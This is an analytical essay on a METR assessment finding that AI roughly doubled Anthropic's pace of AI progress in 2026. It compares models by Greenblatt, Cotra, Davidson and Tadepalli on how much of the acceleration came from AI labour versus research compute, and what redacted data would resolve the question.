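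METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had become about twice as fast, but it would not be surprised by a speed-up nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of Anthropic's August risk report gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both organisations relied on Anthropic's data.

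METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so the gain came mainly from AI helping people work faster.

### What METR could not publish

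Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company told METR it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can partly check the benchmark analysis, but they have to trust METR's judgement that AI was responsible for most of the change.

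*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR was not confident about this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks, which especially limits what readers can learn about hardware. The finding also concerns a company that expected to keep adding chips.

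Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check might have given outsiders a first figure to work with, though it would not have settled how much compute went to experiments.

### Greenblatt's model

How much AI must have helped researchers depends on how much compute they had for their experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, offers a simple model in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

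pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here measures speed, so a value of 4 means AI helps as much as if every employee could think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast without it. Both inputs equal 1 at the old pace of progress. The model leaves out diminishing returns, which ordinary growth in staff and compute had roughly offset, so the multiples make most sense relative to that growth.

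If research compute stays constant, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the labour, because 3.5^0.55 is about 2. If compute also doubles, twice the labour is enough.

Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithmic progress therefore has to be 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate of AI progress.

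| Research compute | Labour needed to double algorithmic progress | Labour needed to double overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, but also 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute. With compute unchanged, doubling algorithmic progress would take 2.7 times the labour in the first case and 10 times in the second.

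This formula sets σ, the elasticity of substitution, to 1, so it has no ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up progress. Under it, a millionfold increase in labour on the same compute would make algorithmic progress about 2,000 times as fast. Because the formula assumes there is no ceiling, it can't be used to test whether one exists, however well it fits the 2026 data. Greenblatt expects it to be roughly right for increases of less than 30 times, and warns that it might be quite wrong beyond that.

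### How much faster Anthropic's researchers work

In a March 2026 survey, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that AI had quadrupled their output. By autumn, informal reports put the gain from internal models at about 12 times.

Such reports are weak evidence. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. In a 2025 METR experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. When Anthropic published the fourfold figure, Greenblatt's own guess was a factor of about 1.55.

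The amount of code employees write is easier to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, wrote a note on what such an increase could mean for research, though some of his colleagues disagreed with it. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding, eight times the code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

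Kwa found that this result hardly changes if code is a poor substitute for other work. Coding would then have to be even faster to explain the extra code, which would leave researchers more time for everything else. The quality of the code affects the result more. If AI helps mostly with low-stakes code, the gain falls to 2.3–2.7. If AI also takes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, roughly as METR's experiment found, the gain falls to about 2. People may also write code that adds little to research and that they wouldn't have bothered to write before.

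In Greenblatt's model, 2.8 times the labour with the same research compute makes overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast. That is well within METR's range but only halfway to a doubling. AI's help with other work could account for the gap, as could newer models, since the code figure is from the second quarter, before the latest ones. Anthropic may instead have given its researchers more compute.

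### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra (2026) reasons backwards from the doubling in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress must have become 2–3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and compute stayed on trend, labour must have grown by the square of that, a factor of 4–9. Cotra also accounts for faster progress using up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months, keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, so the necessary growth may be a factor of about 10.

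This is close to the 12 times that staff report, but the match means less than it seems to, because Cotra's range is wide and in Greenblatt's model 12 times the labour would make overall progress almost three times as fast, not twice. Either diminishing returns or exaggerated self-reports could account for the difference.

Cotra then says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts because of the assessment. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, basing this on what it expected from future models.

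The doubling is good evidence that the feedback loop has begun to work, but extrapolating from it assumes that nothing will weaken the loop. The extrapolation uses a year of data, and Cotra's equal-weights formula sets no upper limit on the speed of research. If compute limits that speed, the estimate of present labour might still be right even if the forecast for next year is badly wrong.

### What a doubling rules out

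Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a more limited conclusion. Davidson separates the feedback loop into three links: more capable models provide more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces more capable models.

Davidson became much more confident in the first link, because two years' worth of progress seems to have produced more labour than expected. Davidson also became slightly more confident in the third link, because some of the acceleration in late 2025 may have come from progress getting easier. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should raise their confidence in the third link by more, because something else must then have made progress faster.

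Hardware matters at the second link, and Davidson changed his mind about that link only a little. The pace of progress doubled while growth in training compute did not speed up. This counts against the view that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth accelerates too, but it doesn't test the view that compute caps the speed of research at several times its old pace.

The next table uses the production function with equal weights to calculate the labour needed to make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, that speedup doubles the overall rate of progress.

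| σ | Research compute on its old trend | Research compute at twice its old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | impossible | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 11.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.83 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 3.1 |

If research compute stayed on trend and AI labour caused the whole acceleration, σ must be above about 0.57. But if the true acceleration was only 1.3 times, at the bottom of METR's range, the same reasoning rules out only values below 0.35. The manufacturing estimate of 0.7 is consistent with both bounds. It would also be consistent with the 12 times that staff report, but those reports are so unreliable that this is weak evidence.

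If σ is 0.7 and research compute stays on trend, algorithmic progress could reach at most about five times its old pace, and AI progress as a whole about 3.7 times. Anthropic would still have been well below that ceiling in October 2026, so the absence of visible bottlenecks is expected whether or not the ceiling exists.

The right-hand column is a bigger problem for estimating σ from this episode. If Anthropic had doubled its research compute relative to trend, every value of σ would require about the same increase in labour, so the episode would not rule out even the strongest bottleneck view in the table. Davidson's argument against that view relies on training compute, but the relevant quantity is the compute available for experiments.

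### Tadepalli's case for research compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks research compute did increase. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so each additional chip becomes more valuable. A company that noticed this would expand research compute in step with the productivity gain.

In Greenblatt's model, if labour and compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Karthik Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives the resulting shares as 44% for AI, 36% for compute and 20% for other causes. Greenblatt's lower exponent for labour, 0.3, would reduce AI's share to 24%.

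Anthropic employees' comments to METR give this some support. One described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another said that only ideas and compute, not code, now held them back. Epoch AI estimates that developers spend less on staff than on research compute, so if budgets reflect each input's weight, labour's exponent is probably not much higher than 0.55.

The split assumes that Anthropic can buy more compute at a constant price, which Tadepalli admits is probably false. Chips were scarce in 2026, and every chip moved from customers to research cost the company revenue. Tadepalli calculates that 80% of the joint credit would go to AI only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5 times with each doubling in quantity. If costs rose that fast, the company would respond to a fourfold increase in labour by expanding research compute only about 1.5-fold.

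Such a steep rise seems unlikely but not absurd. Anthropic could earn several times what it paid to rent its chips, so moving them to research was very expensive whenever it could not rent more. But it did rent many more, and its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Dylan Patel also thought a rising share of Anthropic's new chips was going to research and training.

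The argument also depends on research compute having grown faster than it used to, because ordinary growth was part of the old pace and can't explain an acceleration. Nobody outside Anthropic has the figures to check this. Tadepalli's case gives good reason to doubt that the 80% measures what AI labour did alone, but the 44% is a calculation of what a well-run company would have done, not a measurement of what Anthropic did.

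Tadepalli and METR may disagree less than the percentages suggest. If the extra compute was useful only because AI had removed the coding bottleneck, METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole effect. But Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is more useful for working out what would happen without new chips.

### Growing compute

Anthropic's compute grew throughout the episode, so it is a weak test of what software could do on fixed hardware, even if research compute did not grow unusually fast. Kwa estimates compute growth at about threefold a year, and in Greenblatt's model, tripling research compute increases research effort by about 64%.

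Suppose growth in compute had stopped in October 2026. Training runs would have stopped getting larger, which would have immediately slowed overall progress from 2 times its old pace to about 1.7 times. The number of experiments would also have stopped growing. To make up for the missing compute, AI would have had to increase research labour by an extra factor of about 2.5 every year, on top of whatever growth was already sustaining the new pace.

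That may be possible. The multiple that staff reported rose from 4 to 12 in little more than half a year, and code per contributor rose from 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 8 times two quarters later. But some of this increase in labour probably came from hardware, since a company with more chips can give each researcher more agents.

Evidence on transformers suggests that much algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, the acceleration measured in 2026, when training compute was still growing, is weak evidence of how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing.

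### Data that would separate the readings

The most useful missing data are Anthropic's monthly research compute since early 2024, split between experiments, large training runs and AI agents. If compute for experiments stayed on its old trend, Tadepalli's explanation fails and Davidson's argument against the strongest bottleneck view holds. If it rose well above that trend, AI labour contributed less to the doubling, which is then almost no evidence about σ.

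With research compute on trend, a good measure of labour would also help to estimate σ. If labour had increased about 6 times, that would point to a σ near 1, while an increase of 12 times would point to a σ of 0.7 or to rapidly diminishing returns. Surveys can't reliably distinguish a 6-fold increase from a 12-fold one. Randomised trials could, but METR has found that developers are no longer willing to do enough of their work without AI. Trials that give some teams many more agents than others would avoid this problem.

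Anthropic's records could also show when progress sped up. If it sped up soon after a new model came into internal use, that would suggest AI labour was the cause, while a speed-up soon after a large delivery of chips would suggest compute. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted would be better for this than AECI, which combines the effects of better algorithms and larger training runs.

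The same records could show whether the improvements in each new model came from many small tests or from a few near-frontier experiments.
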